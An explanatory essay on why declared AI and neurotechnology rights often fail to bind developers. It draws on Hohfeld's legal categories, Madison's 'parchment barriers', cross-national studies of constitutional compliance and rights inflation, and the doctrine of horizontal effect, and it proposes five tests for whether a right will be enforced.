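# Why declared technology rights often go unenforced, and how to judge whether an AI or cognitive right will bind developers

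## What a declared right is and what it needs to take effect

On 18 May 2026 the governor of Vermont signed *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026). In it, the state "recognizes" that every individual has six rights over their own mind, including mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorized manipulation of brain activity. The legislators did not specify who must respect these rights or what happens to someone who doesn't.

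Vermont is one of many. Over the past decade legislators, diplomats, White House staff and companies have promised people rights against artificial intelligence, such as a right to learn why a program turned down their loan. They have made similar promises about neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter nervous system activity. These include implants that treat Parkinson's disease and consumer headbands that track sleep. The Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, read 30 user agreements from companies that sell such devices directly to the public. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that in 29 of them the customer gave the company rights that would let it sell the customer's data to others.

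A *declaratory right* is a right stated in a legal or official text that does not itself specify who must do what, or what happens if the right is breached. Many such rights go unenforced, including old ones in national constitutions, partly because the word "right" covers several different legal relations.

### Statements and claims

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished those relations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* describes his four elements. A person has a *privilege* to do something if they have no duty not to do it. For example, anyone may pick up a shell on a beach. A person has a *claim* that someone else do something if that someone owes them a duty to do it, as an employer owes an employee her wages. A *power* is the ability to change one's own or another person's legal position, for instance by promising or consenting. A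 person has an *immunity* when someone else lacks such a power over them, as the US Congress lacks the power to impose a duty to kneel each day before a cross.

All four appear in discussions of technology. The right to wear a brain-stimulating headset at home is a privilege, which imposes no duty on the manufacturer. The right that the manufacturer keep the recordings to itself is a claim, and it exists only if the manufacturer has a duty to do so. Ticking a consent box exercises a power, and often waives that claim. A constitutional clause that stops a parliament from authorizing compulsory brain scans creates an immunity.

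For protection against a company, the claim is the element that matters. Every claim puts a duty on someone else, so a drafter who writes only "everyone has the right to mental privacy" has left out the duty. A child's claim against abuse puts a duty on every other person without needing to list them, because anyone can tell from it what they must not do. It is much less obvious what a headset maker must do to respect mental privacy. It might mean storing nothing, encrypting what it stores, or asking before selling the data, and a company that did any one of these could say it had complied.

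Enforcement also costs money, even for a right to be left alone, because someone has to pay for the courts and the police. The encyclopedia cites the legal scholars Holmes and Sunstein, who argue that once citizens look to the state for enforcement, all rights are rights to a service.

### Madison's parchment barriers

James Madison described the weakness of written limits on power before the United States had a bill of rights, calling them "parchment barriers" in *The Federalist 48*, a newspaper essay of 1 February 1788. He was writing about the separation of powers, not individual rights. Several American states had written the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts into their constitutions and relied on the text to maintain them. Madison examined two of these states. Virginia's constitution declared the branches separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, described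 judges and executive officers who depended on the legislature for their living and so were unlikely to oppose it. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, violated the guarantee of jury trial, and occasionally varied judges' salaries that the constitution required it to keep fixed.

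Eight months later, in a letter to Jefferson of 17 October 1788, Madison applied the argument to declarations of rights. He wrote that he had always favoured a bill of rights but had never thought its absence a material defect. Experience, he said, showed that such a document failed "on those occasions when its controul is most needed". In Virginia he had seen majorities violate the state's bill of rights every time it opposed a popular current. He reasoned that under a king, a charter can rally the people's greater strength against the ruler, but in a republic the majority already has that strength, and no one outside it can make it obey.

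This evidence is thin, since it consists of Madison's own recollections and two states he chose while campaigning for a particular constitution. He also feared majorities and did not consider companies. His reasoning still seems to apply to companies. He expected that people with both an interest in doing wrong and the power to do it would generally do it, and a developer that can profit from brain recordings it already holds has both. But a company, unlike a majority, is subject to a stronger force, because the state can make it obey if the state has taken on that job.

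Madison still saw two uses for a declaration. Its principles might slowly become part of what a nation takes for granted, and so check interest and passion. And if rulers usurped power, the text would be "a good ground for an appeal to the sense of the community". He also warned drafters that absolute restrictions give way in emergencies, and that after repeated violations "they will lose even their ordinary efficacy".

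### The forms a technology right can take

How much a promise can do depends partly on the kind of document that carries it.

A constitutional clause ranks highest, so it prevails over ordinary statutes, and in many countries courts can strike down laws that conflict with it. Spichak reports that Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and that Uruguay, Brazil and Mexico have proposed or passed similar amendments. But constitutions bind the state first, and whether a clause also binds private companies (its *horizontal effect*) varies by country.

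A statute can bind companies directly if the legislature writes it that way. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private entities that collect biometric data to tell people what they collect and how they store and use it. Vermont's act has the same formal authority, but its list of rights doesn't specify what companies must do.

International recommendations have less force than either. In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) explains that such a recommendation is non-binding guidance on which states can base national policies. States are still "politically and morally obliged" to carry out UNESCO recommendations, in the view of Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*. A convention, such as UNESCO's 1960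 treaty against discrimination in education, is binding in international law on the states that join it. Descriptions can blur this difference. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* calls the 2025 text a first attempt at a global "legal framework" before adding that it is not legally binding.

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), which proposed five protections to which everyone in America should be entitled. Its title borrows from the Bill of Rights, one of the most heavily litigated texts in American law, but the blueprint creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government or any other person. The office's *About this Document* describes it as "non-binding" and says it "does not constitute U.S. government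 policy". The blueprint is now in an archive of the Biden White House, under a banner that marks it as historical material.

In Hohfeld's scheme, a company that makes a promise exercises a power that gives the recipient a claim, so a company could in principle bind itself more tightly than UNESCO can bind anyone. In practice, this depends on where the promise appears. A customer can sue over a broken contract term but usually not over a broken promise on a page of AI principles, although in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. The company also chooses the wording and can generally change it for the future.

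### The rights now proposed

Most current proposals for rights protecting the mind go back to 2017. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) argued for four rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity (protection of a person's sense of being the same person over time). *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of law reform in the global South, still treats these four as the most influential framework, though not a closed one. In *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, Yuste, Goering and colleagues (2017) asked governments to add "neurorights" clauses to international treaties. They wrote on behalf of a group of neuroscientists, ethicists and engineers that included people from Google and the neurotechnology start-up Kernel.

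Cognitive liberty is an older idea, which *On Neurorights* (2021) traces to work in the early 2000s by the legal scholars Boire and Sententia. Its best-known advocate now is Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, who describes it in Duke Law Magazine's *Q&A* as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. "Cognitive rights" is a convenient umbrella term for all of these. The 2022 blueprint brings together the rights about automated decisions, though most of them come from earlier privacy and civil rights law.

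| Right | What it would give a person | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Protection from others collecting or sharing information about brain activity without permission | Ienca and Andorno; Yuste, Goering and colleagues |
| Cognitive liberty | Control over one's own mental processes, including the choice to use or refuse neurotechnology | Boire and Sententia; later Farahany |
| Mental integrity | Protection from unauthorized and harmful alteration of neural activity | Ienca and Andorno, widening a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights |
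| Notice of AI use | Knowing that an automated system is in use | Nelson and colleagues |
| Explanation | Understanding how and why the system contributed to an outcome | Nelson and colleagues |
| Human review | The chance to opt out, where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a problem | Nelson and colleagues |
| Non-discrimination | Protection from discrimination by algorithms | Nelson and colleagues; for neural devices, Yuste, Goering and colleagues |

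Ienca and Andorno judge their four rights by criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston, and think all four qualify. One criterion is that a new human right must be "sufficiently precise as to give rise to identifiable rights and obligations". Mental integrity has the strongest case, because a judge could apply their definition. An act threatens mental integrity if it involves direct access to and manipulation of neural signals, happens without informed consent, and results in physical or psychological harm. Mental privacy is less precise, because they leave open when a court or a government might override it. Even a more precisely drafted right would ordinarily give a headset maker no new duties until some state passed a law, because human rights treaties put their duties on states in the first instance.

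Yuste, Goering and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty, noting that even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not legally binding. They called for a convention that would define prohibited actions, with a UN working group to review compliance and recommend sanctions. Farahany puts more weight on persuasion. She hopes that a recognized right will "help shape norms" for companies and governments, much as Madison hoped that declared principles would become part of national sentiment.

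Some lawyers oppose asking for new rights. Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, told Spichak that anyone who asks for them concedes that existing rights do not cover the problem, which gives the other side "a free pass". She would test the existing rights in court first. The advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council also leans toward reinterpreting established rights, according to *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (2025). An old right needs a defendant and a remedy as much as a new one does, so this dispute matters less for enforcement than it might seem. Alegre thinks Europe already has the rules, but she complains that "it's very hard to take a tech company to court".

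### The five tests

Getting to court is one obstacle among several. The *five tests* are questions to ask of any declared right:

1. Who owes the duty?
2. Who can sue?
3. Will a court act?
4. Will a regulator look?
5. Does the remedy cost more than the breach gains?

An ordinary wage claim passes all five. Say a café in the United States withholds 300 dollars of minimum wages from a dishwasher. Federal law requires the employer to pay. The dishwasher can sue in her own name without waiting for an official to act. Judges routinely hear such cases and can order payment. The Department of Labor can inspect the payroll records whether or not she complains. If she wins, the court will normally award her 600 dollars, which is the missing wages plus an equal amount, and make the café pay her lawyer's fees.

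If the café expects to get caught with probability *p*, withholding the wages costs it 600 × *p* dollars on average, leaving legal fees aside, and cheating is profitable whenever *p* is below one half. Some employers do cheat, as one would expect where inspectors are few and workers are afraid to sue. Strength on one test can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, a vigilant regulator with large fines can largely substitute for private lawsuits, and vice versa. But probably nothing can make up for a missing duty-holder, because then there is nobody to sue or inspect.

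For these tests, a right is *binding* when it changes what the *developer*, the company that builds the system, does. (The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system on people, and is often separate from the developer.) Winning a case is not enough to show that a right is binding. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American headset company Emotiv to erase the brain data it had collected on a former senator, but whether the right behind that order is binding depends on what Emotiv and its competitors then did with everyone else's recordings. A right can also bind without a court case, as wage law binds a café that pays its dishwasher in full every Friday and is never sued.

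## What cross-country evidence shows about rights on paper

Madison had only two American states and his own recollections to go on, but researchers can now check whether countries that declare a right go on to respect it. They compare coded versions of national constitutions going back to 1789 with yearly ratings of how almost every government treats its people. Nearly all of this work concerns governments that break their own constitutions, so it applies only in part to technology rights, where the offender may be a company that sells brain recordings. It is still the largest body of evidence on whether declaring a right has any effect by itself.

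### Measuring the gap

Every study of this kind compares two scores. The *de jure* score records which rights a constitution promises, based on coders who read the text and mark whether each right appears. The *de facto* score records the protection people get in practice and comes from separate sources, such as expert ratings.

Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023), in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, credit the first dataset on the gap between constitutional rights and practice to the law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg, who published *Sham Constitutions* in 2013. Law and Versteeg checked 729 constitutions, adopted by 188 countries between 1946 and 2010, for 15 rights ranging from the prohibition of torture to the right to education. To measure practice, they relied mainly on a human rights dataset covering 1981 to 2010 and gave each country up to one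 point per right. A country's score is the points it earned on the rights in its constitution, divided by the number of those rights. A country that promises ten of the 15 rights and earns four points on them scores 0.4.

In I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), Law named Sudan as the worst offender, followed by Zimbabwe. The countries that ranked lowest had promised many rights and failed to uphold them. Countries that promised little did fairly well regardless of how they behaved, so a dictatorship that promises few rights can look better than one that promises many and violates them.

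Gutmann and colleagues built a larger database covering 175 countries from 1900 to 2020 and 14 constitutional rules, including free speech, freedom from torture and judicial independence. Two people code each constitution independently, and a third settles their disagreements. To measure what governments do in practice, the database uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which more than 3,500 country experts rate institutions, typically on a five-point scale. A government counts as complying with a rule if its rating falls in one of the top two categories. For example, a government that generally allows peaceful gatherings but arbitrarily refuses one in rare cases still counts as complying with freedom of assembly.

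Each rule then gets a 1 if the constitution promises it and the government delivers, a 0 if the government breaks that promise, and 0.5 if the constitution leaves it out. If all 14 rules counted equally (a statistical procedure actually weights them), a country that promises and honours one right would score (1 + 13 × 0.5) / 14, or about 0.54. One that promises and honours five would score (5 + 9 × 0.5) / 14, or about 0.68. Law and Versteeg's formula would give both countries a perfect 1. In practice the choice of formula matters little, because the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92.

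The choice of raters matters more. V-Dem also asks its experts directly whether the executive respects the constitution, and their answers correlate with the rule-by-rule scores at only about 0.7. China now scores higher than the United States on this direct question, a result Gutmann and colleagues find difficult to justify. Neither the 15 rights nor the 14 rules includes privacy of any kind, so none of these scores directly measures how countries treat a right like mental privacy.

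Compliance with constitutions rose over the past 120 years, mostly around 1990, when the Cold War ended. It correlates strongly with democracy (0.72) and much less with income (0.26). The most useful finding for a drafter is that compliance is almost half a standard deviation higher where a constitution allows the dismissal of a head of state or government who violates it. About a quarter of the sample has such a rule. An oath to uphold the constitution, which 81 percent have, makes no detectable difference. Gutmann and colleagues compare each country with itself over time, which removes fixed national differences. But leaders who already intend to comply may be the ones who accept a dismissal rule, so the rule could partly reflect good behaviour rather than cause it.

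### Rights with an organisation behind them

An average over 14 rules can hide large differences between rights. Adam Chilton, a law professor at the University of Chicago, joined Versteeg to look for these differences. Comparing countries that have a right with countries that don't is misleading, because countries that care about rights in general may both write them down and respect them.

Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tried to get around this problem when they tested six political rights. They used each country's record of adopting rights since 1946 to estimate how inclined it was to adopt constitutional rights in a given year. From this they estimated how likely it was to adopt a particular right, and they matched countries on that probability. Only *organisational rights*, which people exercise through a standing body such as a union or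 a party, were associated with better protection in practice.

Chilton and Versteeg's book *How constitutional rights matter* (2020) extended the work with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. According to their summary on the blog Summary, Judgment, *Our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, countries whose constitutions contain the right to unionize, the right to form political parties or freedom of religion tend to respect those rights more in practice. They found no such difference for free speech, the prohibition of torture, freedom of movement, the right to education or the right to healthcare. The Berkeley law professor Linos notes in *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis* that they showed the same four comparisons for one right after another, which made it hard for them to tailor the data to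 the theory.

Their explanation starts from a government's near-monopoly on force, which means no text can physically stop it from breaking a promise. It hesitates when a breach would have consequences, such as a lost election or a wave of protests. To impose those consequences, citizens first have to agree that the government crossed a line, which is hard when they disagree about, say, which limits on speech are acceptable. Then enough of them have to act together, though each would be safer staying at home. An organisation can help with both problems by persuading its members that a violation took place and assuring nervous protesters that others will turn up.

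Any group could do this, so the theory also has to explain why only some rights benefit. Collective bargaining requires a union, party politics requires a party, and most believers worship in a group. These organizations exist for other purposes, but a government that attacks the right attacks them too. They keep their members by giving them things outsiders don't get, such as a negotiated wage. They also have legal personality, so they can hold a bank account, sign a lease or sue without exposing one member to all the liability. A campaign group such as the American Civil Liberties Union, by contrast, depends on people who care enough about free speech to fund its work. Age also seems to help, since newly formed protest groups in the Polish case study could not resist a government that was suppressing dissent.

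Chilton and Versteeg don't count free speech, education or health as organisational rights, even though newspapers, schools and hospitals defend them. They argue that such bodies lack the members, the means or the incentives. But a large newspaper seems to have both money and a motive, so a sceptic could suspect that Chilton and Versteeg defined the category partly on the basis of their results.

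Linos raises a different problem, which matters more for technology rights. The theory assumes that a right helps people agree on when someone has broken it, but constitutional language is often vague. She asks whether anyone could prove they were in the right under a rule like "always drive on the side of the road which maximizes safety". A bare right to mental privacy is just as vague, so even a large association of headset users would first have to agree on whether selling averaged sleep data breaches it.

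Linos also applied the theory to the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when more than 133 countries restricted movement inside their borders. She thought religious freedom and union rights seemed somewhat less threatened than free movement or education, though she cautions that it was too early to know which restrictions would last. This is weak support for the theory, because controlling an epidemic requires limits on movement whether or not an organisation defends that right.

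Chilton and Versteeg claim the pattern holds in autocracies and places without independent courts, because many modern autocrats want to appear to follow the constitution. They don't claim the pattern is strong, and they compare even organisational rights to speed bumps, which slow a determined government but don't stop it.

### Long lists of rights

Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that adding more rights may do damage, even if most individual rights change little, for two reasons. First, no government has the resources to fulfil every right at once, so a longer list gives it more freedom to choose later which rights to honour. Second, rights can conflict. A leader who wants to silence critics can say that the crackdown protects someone else's dignity, which makes it harder for citizens to agree that anyone broke the constitution.

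To test this, they counted how many of 102 possible rights each constitution contained, for up to 198 countries from 1946 to 2018. The median country had 24 in 1946 and 44 in 2018. They measured practice with the Human Rights Score, which merges several datasets into one number per country and year, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation better. The score mostly reflects torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment.

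Countries with more rights on paper scored worse. After adjusting for income, population and democracy, the expected score fell from 0.39 for countries at the 10th percentile in number of rights to −0.14 for those at the 90th. The relationship was negative in each of the 73 years, though consistently significant only from about 1980. It was strongest for a group that includes environmental, collective and novel rights, where cognitive rights would probably belong. But countries with many novel rights usually have many rights of every other kind, so this doesn't show that novelty explains the lower scores.

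A comparison between countries can't show whether long lists of rights cause bad practice or troubled countries write long lists. Chilton and Versteeg therefore followed 96 cases of a country adopting a new constitution, from five years before adoption to ten years after. In 23 cases the new constitution contained 55 or more rights, and in the other 73 it contained fewer. The rights-heavy group ended up 0.30 points lower than the rest, or about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups had moved in parallel before adoption, so the rights-heavy countries were not already on a worse path. Chilton and Versteeg admit that the cut-off of 55 is arbitrary, so they repeated the analysis with 41 different cut-offs. The gap was negative every time, but it was statistically significant only when the rights-heavy group was limited to roughly the top 35 percent of cases by number of rights, or fewer.

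The researchers say they know of no large-scale case in which something like chance decided how many rights a country adopted, so they can't rule out that something else caused both the long lists and the bad practice. The difference per right is also far too small to notice. Across countries, each extra right went with a score about 0.011 lower. If the finding is causal, it is a reason to be wary of catalogues of forty new rights, but it has almost no bearing on one clause on brain activity.

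The public doesn't see a trade-off between adding rights and protecting existing ones, at least in Chile. Chilton and Versteeg surveyed 4,046 Chileans in August 2022, less than three weeks before the country voted on a draft constitution with one of the longest lists of rights in the world. Of those asked directly, 76.8 percent said that more constitutional rights are better. In an experiment, respondents imagined a country that already had a constitutional right to healthcare or gender equality and was about to add 5, 10, 15 or 20 new rights. On average they expected the existing right to do slightly better, whether the country added 5 or 20. Voters rejected the draft, with 38.1 percent in favour. The sample was young: about 63 percent of respondents were under 35, against roughly 35 percent of Chilean adults in the census. The survey measures beliefs, which help to explain why drafters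 keep adding rights, but it doesn't show whether adding them does harm.

Chilton and Versteeg examine the mechanism in Russia, whose 1993 constitution is in the top quarter for number of rights. One of them conducted about 40 interviews in Moscow and Kazan in 2017. In 2012, a Moscow court sentenced members of the punk band Pussy Riot to two years in penal colonies for a protest of about 40 seconds in a cathedral, citing the constitutional protection of worship. In 2017, parliament decriminalized a first assault on a family member if it caused pain but did not require hospital treatment. The law's main author defended it by citing the family's constitutional protection. In 2018, parliament ended compulsory teaching of minority languages, citing students' freedom to choose.

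The cases show that officials used some rights as an excuse to restrict others, but not that they needed the excuse. Russia's average score fell from about −1.2 in the five years before 1993 to about −1.8 in the ten years after. Those ten years ended long before the Pussy Riot trial, but they included two wars in Chechnya and state-controlled Gazprom's 2001 takeover of the independent television station NTV, which officials presented as a business dispute. Russia's constitution also has a clause that lets the legislature limit rights to protect morality, health or state security, and parliament routinely copied it into restrictive laws. A shorter bill of rights would have left that clause in place.

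Companies can also use one right to weaken another. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records showing which drugs individual doctors prescribe, after data companies argued that the law violated their right to free speech.

### New constitutions and amendments

Other evidence about new constitutions is encouraging. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, used their compliance database to follow countries for five years before and after every constitutional change since 1900. After a new constitution, governments complied more with property rights, basic rights, civil rights and political rights. New constitutions contained on average over one more of the database's 14 rules than the old ones did, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from governments dropping rules they dislike.

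Amendments alone had no lasting effect. Compliance rose by 0.012 in the year of an amendment but fell by 0.010 three years later, roughly cancelling the gain. It rose by 0.061 in the year after a new constitution, about five times the gain from an amendment, and the improvement lasted.

Much of this gain may come from political change rather than the text of the new constitution. Compliance did not improve significantly in countries that were autocracies after the constitutional change. In countries that had been democracies all along, compliance was already rising, and the new constitution had no detectable additional effect. Compliance departed clearly from its earlier trend only in countries that were becoming democracies. Gutmann and colleagues found that new constitutions still had an effect after they accounted for changes in democracy, but the effect of democratizing was about three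 times as large.

The apparent contradiction with the rights inflation result may arise because the two studies make different comparisons. Gutmann and colleagues compare countries that adopt a new constitution with countries that don't, while Chilton and Versteeg compare long new constitutions with shorter ones. A new constitution may usually help, but a very long one may help less. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a government can keep more of the 14 promises that Gutmann and colleagues track and still torture prisoners. The compliance database still counts against a strong version of the inflation theory, because countries that promise more of the 14 rules don't keep a smaller share of them.

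The amendment result is the one technology campaigners are most likely to hear about, since Chile protected brain activity in 2021 by amending its existing constitution. It deserves less weight than it first appears to, because the study pools amendments of every kind and measures compliance with 14 rules, none of which concerns privacy. The average amendment did not change how many of those rules the constitution contained, and many amendments probably concerned matters like electoral procedure. The study shows that amending a constitution doesn't make a government more law-abiding in general. Finding out whether one carefully drafted amendment gets people the particular thing it promises requires looking at that case.

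### The case for declaring rights anyway

The oldest version of this dispute is about treaties. In 2002 the law professor Oona Hathaway compared countries that had ratified human rights treaties with those that had not, and found that ratifying countries often had worse records than expected. She suggested that ratification can be an easy gesture that relieves pressure on a government to change what it does.

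The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that Hathaway's comparison averaged together countries where a treaty could do nothing and countries where it could do a great deal. People in a stable autocracy cannot safely use the treaty, and people in a stable democracy already have most of what it promises. Citizens of countries in transition between the two have both something to gain and some freedom to organise, and a treaty gives them an agenda, a basis for lawsuits and a standard their government has already accepted. Linos reports that Simmons found the largest improvements in these countries.

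The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking harder for abuse and counting more acts as abuse, so a government seemed to get worse even if its behaviour had not changed. When he corrected for this, ratifying the UN Convention against Torture was associated with better practice, which also supports Simmons's side. Chilton and Versteeg use his corrected scores, so shifting standards are unlikely to explain their results on rights inflation.

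Selection could still explain some of the null results. Countries often write long bills of rights after a dictatorship or a civil war, when their institutions are weak. Several of the countries with the fewest constitutional rights, such as Australia and New Zealand, are rich, old democracies that protect people by other means. Estimating each country's appetite for rights accounts for part of this, but not for rights adopted in response to a specific threat. If a country adds a free speech clause because its politicians have started to jail journalists, the clause might prevent worse treatment even though the data show no improvement. It would then be wrong to conclude that the clause had no effect.

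Another limitation is that the event study of new constitutions stops after ten years. Linos describes an alternative theory in which leaders first repeat the language of rights because others expect it, and a second generation grows up believing it. A ten-year study could not detect that change. The United States ratified the First Amendment in 1791, but the Supreme Court did not strike down an act of Congress for violating free speech until 1965. *Empirical constitutional studies* suggests that officials may be easier to persuade if more people are convinced that constitutional rights make a difference. If so, research showing that a right has no effect could make officials less willing to respect it.

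These are good reasons to doubt that declared rights are useless, but none is a reason to expect a declaration to work without help. The First Amendment took effect slowly, after the ACLU and others began bringing cases in the twentieth century. Simmons, the leading defender of declared rights in this dispute, remarked in passing that religious rights are more likely to be enforced than fair trial rights, because the people who care about fair trials are few and weak. She agrees with Chilton and Versteeg that declared rights take effect through the people who have a reason to use them.

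### Who would defend a technology right

Strictly speaking, none of the proposed technology rights is organisational. A person can keep her brain data private, or ask why a bank refused her a loan, without joining anything. But some of these rights matter to bodies that already exist for other reasons. By Chilton and Versteeg's criteria, they would sort roughly like this:

| Right | Likely defenders | Strength of the constituency |
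|---|---|---|
| Notice, explanation and human review at work | Trade unions, works councils | Strong where staff have such a body |
| Notice, explanation and human review for customers and benefit claimants | Consumer and privacy groups | Weak, since most rely on donors and grants |
| Non-discrimination by algorithms | Civil rights and disability organisations | Moderate: old bodies with lawyers, though people don't need them to exercise the right |
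| Mental privacy | The Neurorights Foundation and similar campaigns; unions, if employers monitor staff | Weak outside work |
| Mental integrity | Associations of patients with implants | Moderate: members have a direct stake, but many also want new devices quickly |
| Cognitive liberty | Some religious groups | Weak outside religion |

The workplace is the clearest case. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 requires studios to tell a writer if any material they hand over came from AI. This is in substance the White House blueprint's right to notice of AI use, but the agreement specifies who must give notice, and the writers' union can bring a grievance. In Germany, an employer needs the consent of the works council, the staff's elected body, before introducing technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree,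 a conciliation board decides. This rule dates from 1972 and doesn't mention neurotechnology, but it would very probably cover a headband that measures whether a lorry driver is tired.

Organisations can do much to strengthen cognitive liberty, as the example of religion shows. In 2006 the US Supreme Court sided with a small church whose members drink a hallucinogenic tea as a sacrament. It upheld an order that stopped the government from interfering while the case went on. The church relied on a statute protecting religious exercise. Someone who wants to take the same drug at home to explore his own mind has no comparable protection, though his claim to control his own mental processes is much the same.

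Organisation also helps the companies that would owe these duties. They already have trade associations, lobbyists and in-house lawyers, and each company has far more at stake in a privacy rule than any one customer does. People who wear a headset at home are poorly placed to defend themselves without an active regulator, because they have no common employer or meeting place and usually only the manufacturer knows who they all are.

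## Who owes the duty: the state, the developer or the deployer

Suppose the owner of a headset finds an organisation willing to fight the manufacturer over the sale of her brain recordings. Its lawyers must first show that the manufacturer owes her a duty, and in most countries a constitutional right alone doesn't establish one. Constitutional rights traditionally bind only the state, which lawyers call *vertical effect*. Ordinary law, such as contract, employment and consumer law, governs what private parties owe each other.

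The United States applies this rule strictly. In 1875 Congress prohibited racial discrimination in inns, theatres and public transport. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883 because the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause restricts state governments, not private businesses. Judges still follow this *state action* rule. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a free speech claim against YouTube by PragerU, a conservative media group, because YouTube is a private company, however many people use it. An American constitutional right to mental privacy, written in the usual way, would limit when the police could seize headset recordings but would not stop the manufacturer from selling them.

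### How a constitutional right can reach a company

The simplest way other countries have tried to get around this limit is *direct horizontal effect*, where a court applies a constitutional right to a private defendant without relying on a statute. South Africa's drafters chose it because apartheid had worked through landlords and employers as well as officials. Under section 8 of their constitution, a right "binds a natural or a juristic person" (a juristic person can be a company) as far as the nature of the right and the duty allows. In *Daniels v. Scribante* (2017), a woman living on a farm wanted to level her floor, install a water supply and add a ceiling, and the people in charge of the property refused to let her. The Constitutional Court ruled for her. Parliament had already passed a land tenure law, but the judges traced the duty to the constitution itself. *Constitutionalizing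 the Private Sphere* (Bambrick, 2026) cites the case as one in which landlords had to ensure dignified living conditions, but these defendants only had to stop obstructing her.

Only some rights in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights have direct horizontal effect, meaning that people can rely on them directly against private parties. In *Bauer* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a widow to claim pay from her late husband's private employer for holiday he had earned but not taken. In 2014, it had refused to apply the Charter's right of workers to information and consultation against a private association in Marseille. The Charter grants paid leave outright, but it grants consultation only under conditions set by EU and national law. Under EU law, a right to mental privacy "as provided by law" would therefore probably not bind a company until legislators passed that law.

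Germany mostly applies constitutional rights to private parties through private law. In 1950 Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The film companies won an injunction because the Civil Code makes people liable for deliberately harming others in a way that offends good morals. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned it in 1958. As Bambrick recounts, the judges held that the constitution's values "radiated" into every area of law, so the civil court should have taken free speech into account when it decided what offends good morals. They did not hold that the film companies themselves owed Lüth free speech.

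This is *indirect horizontal effect*, and it works only through an existing legal rule. A German headset user could argue, for example, that a contract term allowing the sale of her recordings is unfair, and ask the judge to interpret "unfair" in the light of her constitutional rights. In 2019 the same court added that a company dominant enough to resemble the state can owe duties close or even equal to the state's. That could matter for the largest AI developers, though probably not for a headset start-up.

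People harmed by a company can also sue the state for failing in its *duty to protect* them. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, lost his job in 2007 after his employer recorded his private messages on a work chat account. The Romanian courts sided with the employer. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated his right to private life, partly because its courts had not established whether the employer warned him about the monitoring in advance. The judgment was against Romania, so the employer owed him nothing under it. Such cases can force a country to improve its law, but may not affect the company that did the harm.

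The last option is an ordinary statute that expressly puts the duty on companies. Congress did this in 1964, 81 years after the *Civil Rights Cases*, when it banned discrimination by private hotels, restaurants and employers. It relied mainly on its power to regulate commerce between states, which doesn't depend on state action. A statute can set out what a company must do and the penalty for a breach in more detail than any constitution does. But a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

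Frantziou (2020), in *The Horizontal Effect of the Charter*, argues that the direct, indirect and state-mediated forms of horizontal effect are equally valuable, though they work differently. This may be true of the Charter as a system of principles, but the forms are not equal for someone who wants a company to delete a file. A direct claim or a statute gives her an order against the company, while the state's duty to protect gives her a better law some years later.

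### How many constitutions bind private parties

Bambrick, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, counts at least 48 national constitutions, about a quarter of the world's total, that explicitly make rights binding on private parties. In *Horizontal by Design* (2025), the legal scholar Eleni Frantziou analysed the text of 195 constitutions and found that 76 percent, or about 148, set out obligations for rights holders as well as rights. She concludes that the horizontal application of rights, meaning their application between private parties, is normal in constitutions.

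The two counts probably differ because they measure different things. Many constitutions give people duties, such as paying taxes or defending the country, that a customer can't use against a company. Even the narrower kind of count is generous. The Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of constitutional texts, codes whether rights are "binding on private parties as well as the state", in the wording of Constitute's *Binding effect of const rights*. Its coders need an explicit statement, but they accept a sentence telling citizens to respect each other's rights. By this test, 38 of 139 constitutions adopted between 1974 and 2014 bind private parties. A drafter who wants to reach a company should therefore look to the 48, not the 148, and then check whether any court has used the clause.

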